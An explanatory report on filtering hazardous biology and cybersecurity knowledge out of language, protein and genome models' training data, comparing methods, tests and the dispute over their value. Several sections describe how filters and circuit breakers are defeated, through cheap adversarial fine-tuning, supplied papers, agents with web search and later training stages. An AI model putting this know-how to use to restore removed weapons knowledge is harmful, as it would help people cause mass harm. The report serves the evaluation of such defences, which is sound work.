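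The researchers suggest that the token-filtered model only has to distinguish words it has trained on from words it has not. This would also explain why small token-filtered models could distinguish medicine from other subjects but were poor at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. A developer who removes several hazardous subjects may therefore struggle to train a model to respond differently to each.

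### Parameters that the developer can delete

A model still learns from any hazardous text that either kind of filter misses. Gradient routing, which Cloud and others introduced in 2024, is meant to limit the harm from this. Ordinary training calculates a gradient for each parameter, which indicates how to change it to improve the next prediction. Gradient routing controls which parameters each piece of text can change.

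Shilov and colleagues developed a version called selective gradient masking. It works as follows:

1. Before training, the developer reserves a small part of every layer for hazardous knowledge. In the Wikipedia experiment, this was one of 32 attention heads, which move information between tokens, and 64 of 4,096 hidden units, which process each token.
2. When the model trains on text labelled hazardous, the whole network makes the prediction, but the algorithm sets the gradients of all unreserved parameters to zero. Only the reserved ones change.
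3. When it trains on text that is confidently labelled harmless, the algorithm switches the reserved parameters off, so the rest of the network learns to work without them.
4. All remaining text, which may include hazardous documents that the classifier missed, trains the whole network in the usual way.
5. After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero.

The method tolerates missed documents because of the fourth step. Once the reserved parameters have started to specialise, unlabelled hazardous text mostly changes those parameters too. The researchers tested this on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the domain to be removed. In one run they left a fifth of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) unlabelled. After deletion, the model performed about as well on Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, so less than 1% of the unlabelled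 material had leaked into the rest of the network. If a filter had missed the same text, the model would have learned from all of it. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

On Wikipedia, the method removed more biology knowledge than either document filter, with a setback equivalent to 99% of the training computation, or a slowdown of roughly 100-fold. Deleting the biology articles caused a slowdown of about 20-fold. On medicine, chemistry and environmental science, the setback was 38%, between those of the two filters. General knowledge worsened by 5% or 6%, whereas filtering had slightly improved it. Restoring the biology knowledge by fine-tuning took 92 million tokens of biology text, as many as for the stricter filter and seven times as many as for RMU.

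### One run, several models

A developer could keep two copies of such a model, an unrestricted one for vetted biologists and one without the reserved parameters for everyone else. With filtering, this would take two training runs. But the settings that removed biology knowledge best also left the unrestricted model 85% behind an ordinary model on biology. Looser settings reduced that gap to 30%, but deletion then removed somewhat less biology knowledge than filtering did.

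In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) added a small module to each layer of a model for each of four subjects, so that a developer could switch each subject on or off separately. The subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. The researchers trained an 800-million-parameter model once and compared five versions of it, one without any of the subjects and four with one each. These closely matched five models trained separately on filtered data, with a fifth of the training compute.

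When half of the labels were missing, the filtered models performed as well on the restricted subjects as an ordinary model does with 85% of its training. The modular model performed as well as an ordinary model does with 60%, which is better but still leaves much of the knowledge in place. With complete labels, a simpler method did just as well. It trains the main model on harmless data and then adds a small set of extra parameters for each restricted subject. This method did no better than filtering when labels were missing, and it worked less well when several subjects were switched on together.

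Roland and colleagues trained models with up to 5 billion parameters, though only once at each of the two largest sizes. They evaluated the models by their loss on text and do not know how later chat training would affect the separation. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applied gradient routing to models with 8 and 32 billion parameters, but these models were already pretrained, and the goal was to isolate unwanted behaviour.

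### Removable experts

Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, adapted selective gradient masking to trained mixture-of-experts models. Each layer of these models contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each token. The researchers added eight experts to every layer, copied from existing experts that were used more for hazardous text than for ordinary text. They then weakened the originals and continued training. During this training, hazardous text updated only the new experts, ordinary text could not be routed to them, and extra penalties taught the router to keep the two kinds of text apart. Finally, the researchers deleted the new experts.

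The tests covered three open-weight models with up to 35 billion parameters. The table gives accuracy on WMDP's biology questions, where guessing scores 25%.

| | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2% | 83.4% | 78.9% |
| New experts deleted | 62.9% | 64.3% | 70.2% |
| New experts deleted, then unlearning | 32.4% | 29.6% | 33.6% |
| The same model after further fine-tuning | 63.0% | 64.6% | 55.7% |
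| Fine-tuned with the experts in place, which are then deleted | 42.8% | 55.0% | 41.3% |

Deleting the experts left most of the knowledge in the model, because the original model had already stored it throughout its parameters. A round of RMU brought scores close to chance. The finished models also scored 4 to 6 points lower on MMLU than the originals, with most of the loss in biology and health.

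Jin and colleagues emphasise the last row, in which the developer does all the fine-tuning before deleting the experts. That is useful for a company preparing a release. But someone who downloads the model no longer has those experts, so their situation is closer to the row above, where much of the knowledge came back even though the researchers had removed life-science material from the fine-tuning data. An attacker would presumably include it. The result in that row was still better than with unlearning alone, after which the same fine-tuning brought scores to between 71% and 81%.

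### Choosing between them

| | Documents | Tokens | Deletable parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label errors | The model learns from everything the filter misses | The same, but the classifier can learn from rough labels | Reserved parameters absorb much of what the labels miss |
| Collateral loss | Harmless text in flagged documents, and some neighbouring science | Less biology for the same loss of medicine | Some neighbouring science and a little general knowledge |
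| Cost | Under 1% of training computation in *Deep Ignorance* | Perhaps 1–2% for a model of similar size | About 5–6% in the Wikipedia test, but one run can replace several |
| Largest published comparison | 6.9 billion parameters | 1.8 billion | 5 billion in pretraining, 35 billion when added later |

The scales in the last row are small compared with current models, and researchers disagree about what will happen at larger ones. In experiments by Rathi and Radford and by Roland and colleagues, filtering became more effective as models grew. Roland and colleagues suggest that small models mostly learn general features of language, which they can learn from any text, while larger ones depend more on the specialist text that the filter removes. But larger models also learn more from each example. Shilov and colleagues cite data-poisoning research in which the number of malicious documents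 needed to change a model's behaviour stayed roughly constant as models grew. If hazardous knowledge works the same way, a filter that misses a fixed share of documents will fail at some model size. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists this as an open question.

For a developer about to pretrain a single model, deleting documents is the sensible default because it fits into existing data pipelines, has been tested at the largest scale, and lets staff read what they remove. Token filtering is worth the extra work when hazardous passages are scattered through text that the model needs, as virology is in biomedical papers. The developer should first train small models with each filter and compare their performance on neighbouring subjects. If the classifier misses many documents, or if vetted users need the full model, deletable parameters look more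 attractive, although Roland and colleagues acknowledge that the added complexity may deter developers. Removable experts mainly suit a company that has already trained its model and cannot afford to retrain it from scratch.

Some subjects are poorly suited to all of these methods. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrow behaviours. In cybersecurity, defenders and attackers need much of the same knowledge, so removing it would harm both. A company that runs its model as a service can keep that knowledge and restrict who may use it, but the developer of an open-weight model has to decide before release whether to make it available to everyone or no one.

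## Testing what a filtered language model still knows and how cheaply it relearns

A developer who publishes a model's parameters cannot repair a bad filter afterwards, so they have to test before release how much of the target knowledge the model still has and how much effort it would take to restore the rest. O'Brien and colleagues published the fullest tests of both, on models they trained on data filtered with their keyword list and classifier.

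### The *Deep Ignorance* models

The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. They used 500 billion tokens of web text for pretraining and 50 billion tokens of a richer mix for annealing, almost a quarter of it from academic papers. One run took about five days on 128 H100 chips. The models had to know enough biology for the team to measure what filtering removed, but the team settled for a score of about 50% on WMDP's biology questions so that it could use the rest of its compute to train more filtered versions.

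Both filters used only the keyword list on the pretraining data, which removed 8.42% of the documents. In annealing, the strong filter again used only the list and removed 9.36%, while the weak filter added the classifier and removed 4.96%. For the weak filter, the researchers replaced the deleted documents with others that the list had flagged and the classifier had cleared, so the model still trained on about as much science. Both filtered models trained on a little of their data twice to reach the same 550 billion tokens as the unfiltered one.

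| | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, all 1,273 questions | 52.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| The 405 easiest to guess | 73.3% | 49.1% | 56.8% |
| The other 868 | 43.2% | 34.7% | 33.9% |
| WMDP biology without visible options | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 76.4% | 75.7% | 76.9% |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 47.1% | 47.3% | 54.1% |
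| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 55.8% | 55.9% | 55.8% |

Guessing would score 25% on the WMDP and MMLU rows. Neither filter did much harm outside its target. The strong one lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points, and the weak one caused no measurable drop. The seven-point gain on LAMBADA looks like noise, because the unfiltered model scores 51.9% on that test elsewhere in the same paper.

The researchers also found no notable loss in high-school and college biology. But they left MMLU's virology and medical genetics questions out of that comparison because the subjects overlap with WMDP. A filter like this would probably do the most damage in those subjects, so the experiment doesn't show what a medical school would lose by using a filtered model.

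### Questions that a model can answer without the knowledge

Someone who knows no biology could score 46% on WMDP's biology questions by always picking the longest option. Both filtered models scored lower than that, and the unfiltered model scored less than seven points higher. A raw score on this benchmark therefore partly measures how well a model uses clues in the wording.

To correct for this, O'Brien and colleagues showed three larger models the four options without the question. The models still chose correctly between 50% and 55% of the time. One of them is unlikely to have memorised the answers, because its training data ended in December 2023, before WMDP appeared. The researchers removed the 405 questions that all three models got right and kept the other 868.

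They also ran a test in which the model never sees the options together. Software feeds the model the question followed by each answer in turn, and records how probable the model finds it. For an answer *a* of *n* tokens to a question *q*:

score(a | q) = (1/n) Σ log p(aᵢ | q, a₁, …, aᵢ₋₁)

The answer with the highest score counts as the model's choice. Dividing by *n* keeps long answers from losing just because of their length. The model cannot compare the options in this test and rule out implausible ones. The format does not suit questions with an answer such as "all of the above", so the researchers dropped 197 questions and kept 1,076.

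How much the filter removed depends heavily on which of these tests one uses. On the 868 multiple-choice questions, the strong filter left about half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing:

(34.7 − 25) / (43.2 − 25) ≈ 0.53

The weak filter left 49%, compared with 67% in the experiment by Chen and colleagues. When the models couldn't see the answer options, the strong filter left nothing and the weak filter left 16%. The claim that filtering brought the models close to chance holds only for this last test.

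The filtered model probably got some of the multiple-choice questions right by using common sense to rule out options, since a question that one of the three larger models answered incorrectly may still contain clues. Someone who wanted help with a weapon would ask open questions, so the test without options is closer to real misuse. That test is also hard for every model of this size. Even the unfiltered model scored only 36%, which leaves little difference between the scores of a model that knows the material and one that is guessing.

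A filter could also lower scores by accident, by deleting the exam-style documents from which a model learns how multiple-choice questions work. To check, the researchers gave the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one extra training on almost 99,000 multiple-choice documents, after removing any that the keyword list flagged. Both gained about two points on the 868 questions, leaving the gap between them unchanged, so a lack of practice with multiple-choice questions does not explain the filtered model's low score.

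### The cost of putting the knowledge back

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it on the subject that filtering removed. Most earlier attempts to prevent this modified a model that was already trained. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, one of the strongest of these methods.

Circuit breaking adds small sets of trainable parameters, called adapters, to several layers of the model and trains them to leave the model's activations unchanged on harmless text. The adapters are also trained to turn the activations for hazardous text at right angles to their original direction, so that later layers cannot use them. Another version that was tested adds latent adversarial training, in which an algorithm disturbs the activations during training to bring out the unwanted knowledge, and the model learns to withstand this.

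| Test | Filtering | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | Slightly better without options | Slightly better with options |
| Sample questions and answers in the prompt | Better than no safeguard | Better still |
| Direct tampering with activations | Better without options | Better with options, if combined with adversarial training |
| Further training on harmless text | No change | Fails quickly |
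| Further training on hazardous papers | Still protects at the end | Fails much sooner |
| A relevant abstract in the prompt | No protection | Protects |
| Hazardous papers in training, then an abstract in the prompt | No protection | No protection |

The row on harmless text matters to ordinary companies because a firm that adapts a model to its own documents could accidentally destroy the circuit breaking and not notice. Training the filtered models on Wikipedia articles, by contrast, taught them nothing about the target subject. Models with both safeguards did best overall, but the attack in the last row defeated each safeguard alone and the two together.

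The adversarial fine-tuning ran for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of WMDP's hazardous papers. These included the papers that experts had used to write the test questions, so the attack came close to training on the test itself. The filtered models improved on the test but still scored well below the unfiltered one. Earlier safeguards had generally failed within several hundred steps, and few researchers had tried attacks of more than 1,500.

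In money, the attack costs very little. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one such run takes close to 10 hours on a single H200 chip, or about $50 at $5 an hour. They conclude that somebody with a suitable dataset could reverse the *Deep Ignorance* filter for less than $100. The usual rule of six operations per parameter per token gives a similar answer:

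6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (3.05 × 10⁸) ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations

That is a little over six hours on one H100 at the speed O'Brien and colleagues reached in pretraining. "Reverse" is too strong a word, however, because the filtered models had not caught up with the unfiltered one by the end of the run, and the researchers did not measure how much more training that would take. But a hobbyist could still manage even ten times the estimate.

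O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone with the skill and equipment for 100 training steps could run a few thousand more at almost no extra cost. They expect getting the training text to be the main obstacle, because WMDP's datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 and a truly hazardous collection would need rarer expertise. That figure probably overstates the obstacle for published science. It includes the cost of writing exam questions, which an attacker does not need, and the papers came from PubMed, a public index of medical research. Their argument is more persuasive for knowledge that nobody has written down in one place.

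The document-filtered and token-filtered models in *DETER* caught up after training on less than a thousandth as much text. The two experiments differ in subject, model size and test, so a developer cannot use either result to estimate how much text another model would need to catch up.

### How removed knowledge returns

Adversarial fine-tuning takes some skill, but users and developers can also restore filtered knowledge in more ordinary ways. Researchers have demonstrated some of these and only suspect others.

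The simplest way to give a filtered model the missing knowledge is to supply a document that contains it. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of hazardous papers, each meant to be hard for a non-expert but trivial with the abstract at hand. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Filtering had removed knowledge but not the ability to read and apply a text, so a model with web search can recover much of the missing information.

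In 2025 the researchers played this down in a footnote, arguing that a person who can search for a paper can read it without a model's help. O'Brien has since said that this reasoning suited the chatbots of the time. By autumn 2026, agents could search, read and run experiments around the clock, and O'Brien found them a great help with programming despite already knowing how to program.

A company that runs its model as a service can benefit from the same property. It could keep dual-use papers in a separate library and let the model consult them only in conversations with vetted biologists.

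Later training stages can also bring knowledge back. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, noticed its model getting better at exploiting software flaws as later training grew, although nobody had set out to teach it this. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company traced the skill to security-related text in the midtraining data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. A developer who filters only the pretraining corpus would miss both sources.

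A more speculative risk is that synthetic data could restore the facts that the filter removed. Developers often train on text written by another model, such as textbooks and worked answers, which could contain those facts if nobody filtered that model's data. No experiment described here has measured this kind of leak, but one from O'Brien and colleagues gives some reason for concern. They had Claude rewrite the hazardous papers with false content, in a subtle version and a blatant one, and mixed the results into the annealing data in the hope of making relearning harder. This slowed relearning slightly at best, and it often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that the biology-like prose helped the models exploit clues in the test without teaching them any true facts. Either way, a developer should put synthetic text through the same filter as everything else.

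A capable model might also work out the missing knowledge from harmless science, as people once did. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* cites experiments in which models inferred general facts that their training data only implied. It leaves open whether dangerous capabilities can emerge in practice from text that passed a filter. This remains a conjecture for weapons knowledge, and WMDP would test it poorly because most of its questions are factual and few require a long chain of reasoning.

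None of these routes is needed when the unwanted behaviour requires no special knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues attacked two 1.7-billion-parameter models from other researchers, one of them trained on data without toxic and harmful text. The filtered model was only slightly harder to fine-tune into obeying harmful requests than the unfiltered one, and examples in the prompt swayed it more easily. Filtering probably helps less here because a model can learn to comply from almost anything, whereas a precise fact appears in few documents.

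### The dispute over frontier models

Anthropic decided that filtering training data was the wrong approach for chemical and biological weapons, according to Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards there. Removing only text directly about such weapons had a fairly small effect on what its models could do, and broader filters had mixed results. Wei thought that an effective filter would probably have to remove so much biology and chemistry that scientists would find the model much less useful, and that even this protection would weaken as models did more of their own research. Anthropic instead uses classifiers that check what users ask and what the model answers.

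This is more pessimistic than the result from Chen and colleagues, who found no significant loss of useful knowledge. Wei gave no figures, so outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic tried a stronger filter, tested larger models or demanded more protection.

Some critics go further and argue that even a perfect filter would be redundant. If a model's parameters held no trace of the dangerous knowledge, an agent built on it could still find that knowledge through search and reasoning. The developer would then have to train the agent not to do this or watch for it, and a developer who could do either reliably would not need the filter.

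O'Brien began the reply to Wei by asking for missing details, including whether Anthropic had replaced the deleted documents with harmless ones from neighbouring fields. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien said, substituting general biology documents had prevented most of the damage to the models' knowledge of ordinary biology. Based on those models, a developer could reduce dangerous knowledge and keep a college-level understanding of biology.

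O'Brien also argued that the answer depends on whom the developer is worried about. If the danger comes from the general public and only a few scientists need dual-use knowledge, a developer can release a filtered model widely, then train a copy on the removed text and restrict that copy to registered biologists. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its refusals and run it without monitoring, so the argument that filtering is redundant fails for such models.

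O'Brien is right about the threat model, but the claim about college-level biology has less support because it comes from models that scored 45% on MMLU and never had much advanced biology to lose. Wei is concerned about models used by working scientists, for whom the problems begin where college biology meets virology research. The case for an aggressive filter is weak for a service with good monitoring. Filtering an open-weight model raises the cost of misuse from almost nothing to the price of a dataset and some rented computing time, which should stop casual misuse but not someone with a little money and training in biology.

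O'Brien has since moved closer to the critics. In autumn 2026, O'Brien wrote that filtering alone is not enough for open-weight models and regretted that the 2025 paper may have been too optimistic. O'Brien now worries that companies will treat filtering as a complete solution and neglect research into models that resist further training.

### Results from larger models and agents

Filtering was more effective for larger models in both *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* and the experiments by Roland and colleagues, but today's largest models are hundreds of times bigger than any model tested in that work.

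OpenAI tested its filtered gpt-oss models as an attacker might use them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes how the company trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology, with web browsing. The trained model still did worse than o3, an OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" risk level, and it may have been marginally more capable in biology than other open-weight models. OpenAI took this as support for publishing the parameters. The results are weak evidence that the filter worked, because OpenAI compared the model with o3 and other companies' models, and a comparison with an unfiltered gpt-oss would have been more informative. *Open Technical Problems* counts gpt-oss as a case in which filtering was ineffective.

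Moonshot AI did compare its filtered model with an unfiltered version, for a much larger model and a different hazard. Before introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, the company removed security-related data from the model's training data and kept general programming tasks. The model is in the 3-trillion-parameter class, and Moonshot planned to publish its parameters. The company then tested whether the model, acting as an agent with the source code and a short hint, could produce a working attack on recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. The test ran in a controlled environment. The model scored 81.0%, against 90.5% for a similar version trained without the filtering, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026).

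The filtered model failed about twice as often, but it still solved four tasks out of five and did better than its unfiltered predecessor, Kimi K3. Moonshot had the modest goal of not letting its open-weight models "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It compared K3.1 Pro with closed models that had been public for at least three months and found that K3.1 Pro was still behind them.

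This is weak evidence about filtering from the start of pretraining. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of Kimi K3 with more post-training, and by Maier's account the company removed security data only from midtraining and reinforcement learning. The model therefore presumably kept whatever K3 had learned about hacking in pretraining. Cybersecurity is also unusually hard to separate from ordinary programming, and the agent could read the relevant code. There is still no comparable public test for biology on a large model whose developer filtered the data from the start of pretraining.

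### A test plan

The most useful baseline is an unfiltered model with the same architecture, number of training tokens and data, apart from what the filter removed and what replaced it. Few developers can afford to train an unfiltered version of their largest model, so they should train filtered and unfiltered pairs at several smaller sizes and see whether the filter's effect grows or shrinks as model size increases. They should also decide what counts as failure before they see any scores. The limits below are reasonable starting points for an open-weight release.

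| What to measure | Baseline | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Target knowledge, on questions without options and on new expert questions that the filter's designers have not seen | The twin, and chance | The filtered model keeps more than a quarter of the twin's advantage over guessing |
| Neighbouring science, including virology and medical genetics | The twin | A loss larger than the difference between two unfiltered runs |
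| Target knowledge after training on harmless text | The same model before that training | A clear rise |
| Target knowledge after training on relevant papers, with increasing budgets | The twin, and a twin with circuit breaking | The filtered model catches up with the twin for less than the expected attacker could spend on data and computation |
| Long tasks with web search and supplied documents, before and after such training | The twin with the same tools, and the best open-weight model already public | The filtered model matches the twin, or clearly beats the public model |
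| Target knowledge after annealing, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | The same model at the end of pretraining, and the twin after the same stage | The gap to the twin closes |

Both *Deep Ignorance* filters meet the limit in the first row on questions without options but fail it on multiple choice, so a developer should report results for both formats. Small differences between filters mean little, because with 868 questions, sampling error alone is about three points in either direction, more than the gap between the strong and weak filters.

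For the row on long tasks, experts need to write and grade the work, since WMDP contains no tasks that take days. A filtered model is also most likely to fail this row. A company that runs its model as a service can restrict search results and monitor conversations. The developer of an open-weight model should assume that attackers will have those documents and tools, and make the release decision as if the filter had not worked.

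## Filtering sequence data for protein and genome models

Protein and genome models are AI models that learn biology from sequence data instead of text. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters, using a different letter for each of the 20 standard amino acids. They write DNA with four letters, one for each base. The models train on huge collections of these strings by predicting letters, much as a language model predicts words. In the process, they learn regularities that evolution has produced, such as which changes a protein can tolerate. For viruses, this knowledge is dual-use because it could help someone make a virus more dangerous.

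Developers usually publish the parameters of these models. Most are small enough for a university laboratory to run and adapt, and biologists expect to be able to check and build on each other's tools. According to the Arc Institute's *Evo 2* update of March 2026, people had downloaded its genome models more than 100,000 times from one website in about a year. Most protein and genome models do not converse, so developers cannot simply train them to refuse requests and usually rely on filtering the training data instead.

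### Sorting by organism and by resemblance

Keyword filters don't work on sequences, which contain no words, but public databases record the organism each sequence came from. Developers can therefore filter by taxonomy, the tree in which biologists arrange organisms into species, genera, families and larger groups. They can remove every sequence in a branch from the training data without judging whether each one is hazardous.

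This method depends on accurate and complete records. When Maiwald and colleagues built such a filter, they had to match nine entries on government control lists to the taxonomy by hand, and they added three viruses that cause human disease but had no human host on record. Filtering by taxonomy can also miss viral genes in other organisms' genomes, because many animals carry remnants of ancient infections that databases file under the animal's name.

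A developer can find some of these by searching for homologues, sequences that resemble each other because they share an ancestor. Maiwald and colleagues removed any protein that matched a viral one at 30% or more of its positions, over at least 80% of its length. The search flagged about 1.9 million proteins that the databases did not label as viral, more than four times the number labelled as viral. Many of these are presumably ordinary cellular proteins that the filter removed by mistake.

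### What Evo 2 and ESM3-open left out

Evo 2 is a family of genome models with up to 40 billion parameters, trained on as many as 9.3 trillion bases. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues report excluding from the training data the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. They kept bacteriophages, which infect only bacteria and may be useful against antibiotic-resistant infections. Scientists have since used a fine-tuned Evo 2 to design new bacteriophages, and 16 of the 285 designs they tested worked.

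Brixi and colleagues checked the exclusion in three ways. Evo 2 predicted the excluded kind of genome poorly. Its scores for mutations in proteins from human viruses did not correlate with the effects measured in laboratories. When the team tried to make it generate such proteins, the results were close to random. But the team warned that further training might undo the safeguard.

ESM3-open is a protein model from the company EvolutionaryScale. Its *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1* reports that the company removed virus-related data and some proteins from organisms on a US government list of dangerous agents and toxins. This filter covers more viruses than Evo 2's, which left bacteriophages in. ESM3-open also accepts keywords describing what a protein should do, and EvolutionaryScale filtered out potentially harmful ones.

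### Pairs of models with and without viral proteins

Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, published the most informative test of this kind of filter in October 2026. They trained protein models from scratch using the design of ESM-2, a widely used model family, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Each model trained on about 315 billion tokens, with one token per amino acid. At each size, they trained one model on unfiltered data and others on data with progressively smaller groups of proteins removed.

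| Tier | What the filter removed | Proteins removed | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | All viral proteins and their homologues | 2,363,337 | 4.8% |
| 1 | All viral proteins | 434,907 | 0.9% |
| 2 | Proteins from virus families that infect eukaryotes | 130,503 | 0.3% |
| 3 | Proteins from virus families that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.1% |

The 3-billion-parameter model was trained only in unfiltered, tier 0 and tier 1 versions. Two narrower groups, viruses on government control lists and influenza A, were used only for testing.

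The models did three tasks. The simplest was masked language modelling, which is also how ESM-2 trains. Software hides an amino acid, and the model assigns a probability to each kind that could fill the gap, using the letters on both sides. For a protein of *n* amino acids, hidden one at a time, the loss is:

loss = −(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ | all the other amino acids)

Lower values are better. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, and a rise of 0.1 nats means the model's typical probability for the correct amino acid has fallen by about 10%.

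Mutation effect prediction tests whether the model knows which changes damage a protein. For a change from amino acid *a* to *b* at position *i*, the score is:

score = log p(xᵢ = b) − log p(xᵢ = a)

The researchers compared the model's ranking of mutations with rankings from laboratory experiments, 31 on viral proteins and 186 on other proteins. A rank correlation of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no relationship.

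Contact prediction is the task of finding amino acids that are far apart in a protein's chain but touch when it folds. The researchers trained a simple classifier to find these pairs from the model's attention, the weights that govern how much each position influences another. They measured how many of the classifier's most confident predictions were right.

### The loss grows with the model

Removing all viral proteins (tier 1) barely affected the smallest models but clearly affected the largest. The table shows the change on viral proteins relative to an unfiltered model of the same size.

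| Parameters | Rise in loss (nats) | Change in correlation for mutations | Change in contact precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.006 | +0.001 | No clear loss |
| 35 million | 0.019 | −0.002 | No clear loss |
| 150 million | 0.074 | −0.019 | −1.6 points |
| 650 million | 0.125 | −0.068 | −1.7 points |
| 3 billion | 0.173 | −0.124 | −2.8 points |

For mutations, only the last two changes were statistically significant. Removing the homologues as well raised the largest model's loss by about 0.26 nats, so the probability it typically gave the correct amino acid was about 23% lower.

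On non-viral proteins, the loss changed by at most 0.008 nats in either direction, and the mutation scores barely changed. Contact prediction improved slightly at the largest model size. Training on viral proteins evidently did little to improve the models' performance on other proteins.

The gap widened because unfiltered models improved faster as they grew, which fits the results from token filtering in language models. Filtered models also improved. From the smallest size to the largest, they gained about 36% as much as unfiltered models on viral mutations, though with so few experiments the true figure could be anywhere from 13% to 60%. A larger filtered model therefore falls further behind an unfiltered model of the same size, but may still perform better on viruses than a smaller filtered model.

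### One family accounts for most of it

Among families with at least 20 test proteins, retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about 78% of the added loss in the largest tier-1 model. They were also the only family for which the researchers could be confident that mutation prediction got worse. Across nine experiments on influenza's family, the correlation fell by 0.018.

The likely reason is that the unfiltered models were much better at retroviral proteins than at any others, so filtering could reduce their performance more there. The average is therefore a misleading measure of safety. In the 650-million-parameter model, viruses on government control lists accounted for only 5% of the added loss and influenza A for 0.3%. Filtering had little effect on these viruses, mostly because the models had learned little about them. Other protein models perform better on viruses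 than ESM-2 does, and filtering might affect them more.

The effect also stayed mostly within the families that the researchers removed. At 650 million parameters, the broadest filter deleted 42 times as many proteins as the narrowest but raised the loss on viral proteins only 1.6 times as much. A developer worried about human viruses could therefore use a narrow filter and leave bacteriophages in the data. The case for a broader filter gets stronger with model size, since the extra effect of removing homologues more than doubled between the two largest models.

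### Restoring performance for less than $80

Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral proteins they had withheld. At every size, average performance returned to the level of the unfiltered model on both letter prediction and mutation effects. The most expensive case, letter prediction in the largest model, took between 14 and 24 exaFLOPs (an exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ operations). They assumed that an H100 chip would run at 34% of its peak speed and rent for $4 an hour:

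(14 to 24) × 10¹⁸ / (0.34 × 989 × 10¹²) ≈ 12 to 20 hours, or $47 to $79

The range is wide because the researchers tested this model at only four points during fine-tuning. Even the upper figure is about 0.4% of the computation used for pretraining. Recovering mutation prediction cost less, roughly $16 to $23 on the same assumptions. Because retroviruses dominated the earlier results, the researchers repeated the fine-tuning without them, and performance on the other viruses recovered at a similar cost.

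The price rose steeply with model size because larger models, although they learned faster, had a bigger gap to close. Maiwald and colleagues suggest that it could become a real obstacle for much larger models. That is possible, but even a thousandfold increase would bring the price to only $80,000, and nobody has tested whether the trend continues.

Fine-tuning the largest tier-0 model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins also restored some of the lost ability, closing 63% of its original gap on viral mutations. An unfiltered model improved with the same training and stayed ahead, so the filter still had an effect. In *Deep Ignorance*, by contrast, training on harmless text did not improve the filtered language models' performance on the target subject.

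The researchers trained each model only once, and for less than a third as many steps as the original ESM-2. The gap was still growing when they stopped, so they may have underestimated the effect of filtering. They also measured how well models predict viral proteins, but no benchmark yet can be used to estimate from that how much a model would help someone cause harm.

### Why the Evo 2 experiments left the question open

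Two earlier groups had fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Evo 2 on kinds of genome excluded from its original training data. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, found that the model got better at predicting unseen viruses after fine-tuning on human viruses. A control model fine-tuned on bacteriophages also improved a little, and the difference between the two on unseen viruses was not statistically significant. The model trained on human viruses also became somewhat better than chance at recognising one kind of mutation, but did much worse than an existing specialised tool.

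Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, found that relearning carried over easily between closely related viruses but much less well between distant ones. Without fine-tuning Evo 2, they also trained a simple predictor on its internal activations and some laboratory measurements. The predictor ranked viral mutations about as well as one version of ESM-2. This suggests that the developers' checks, which looked only at Evo 2's outputs, missed some of what it had learned. However, the same method worked about two-thirds as well on a language model that had never been trained on DNA sequences, so much of the success probably came from the measurements.

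Neither group had an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so nobody can tell how much ability the exclusion removed or how much of it fine-tuning restored. Wei and colleagues used ESM-2 as a reference, but it is a different kind of model with different training data. Training an unfiltered Evo 2 would be expensive, since the largest Evo 2 took several hundred times as much computation as the largest model in the ESM-2 study. Evo 2's developers would also have had to build the model they were trying to avoid.

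Fine-tuning a model takes skill in addition to the cost of computing, but the need for skill is becoming less of an obstacle. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* lists, as one of the risks from language models, that they can help people remove safeguards from open-weight biological models. It concludes that filtering slows or deters misuse but does not block it when the data are public.

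### Controlling the data

If relearning needs data, governments could restrict the data. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, propose five Biosecurity Data Levels with increasingly strict controls. (Maiwald and Black are among the co-authors.)

| Level | Kind of data | Access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nearly all biological data | Open |
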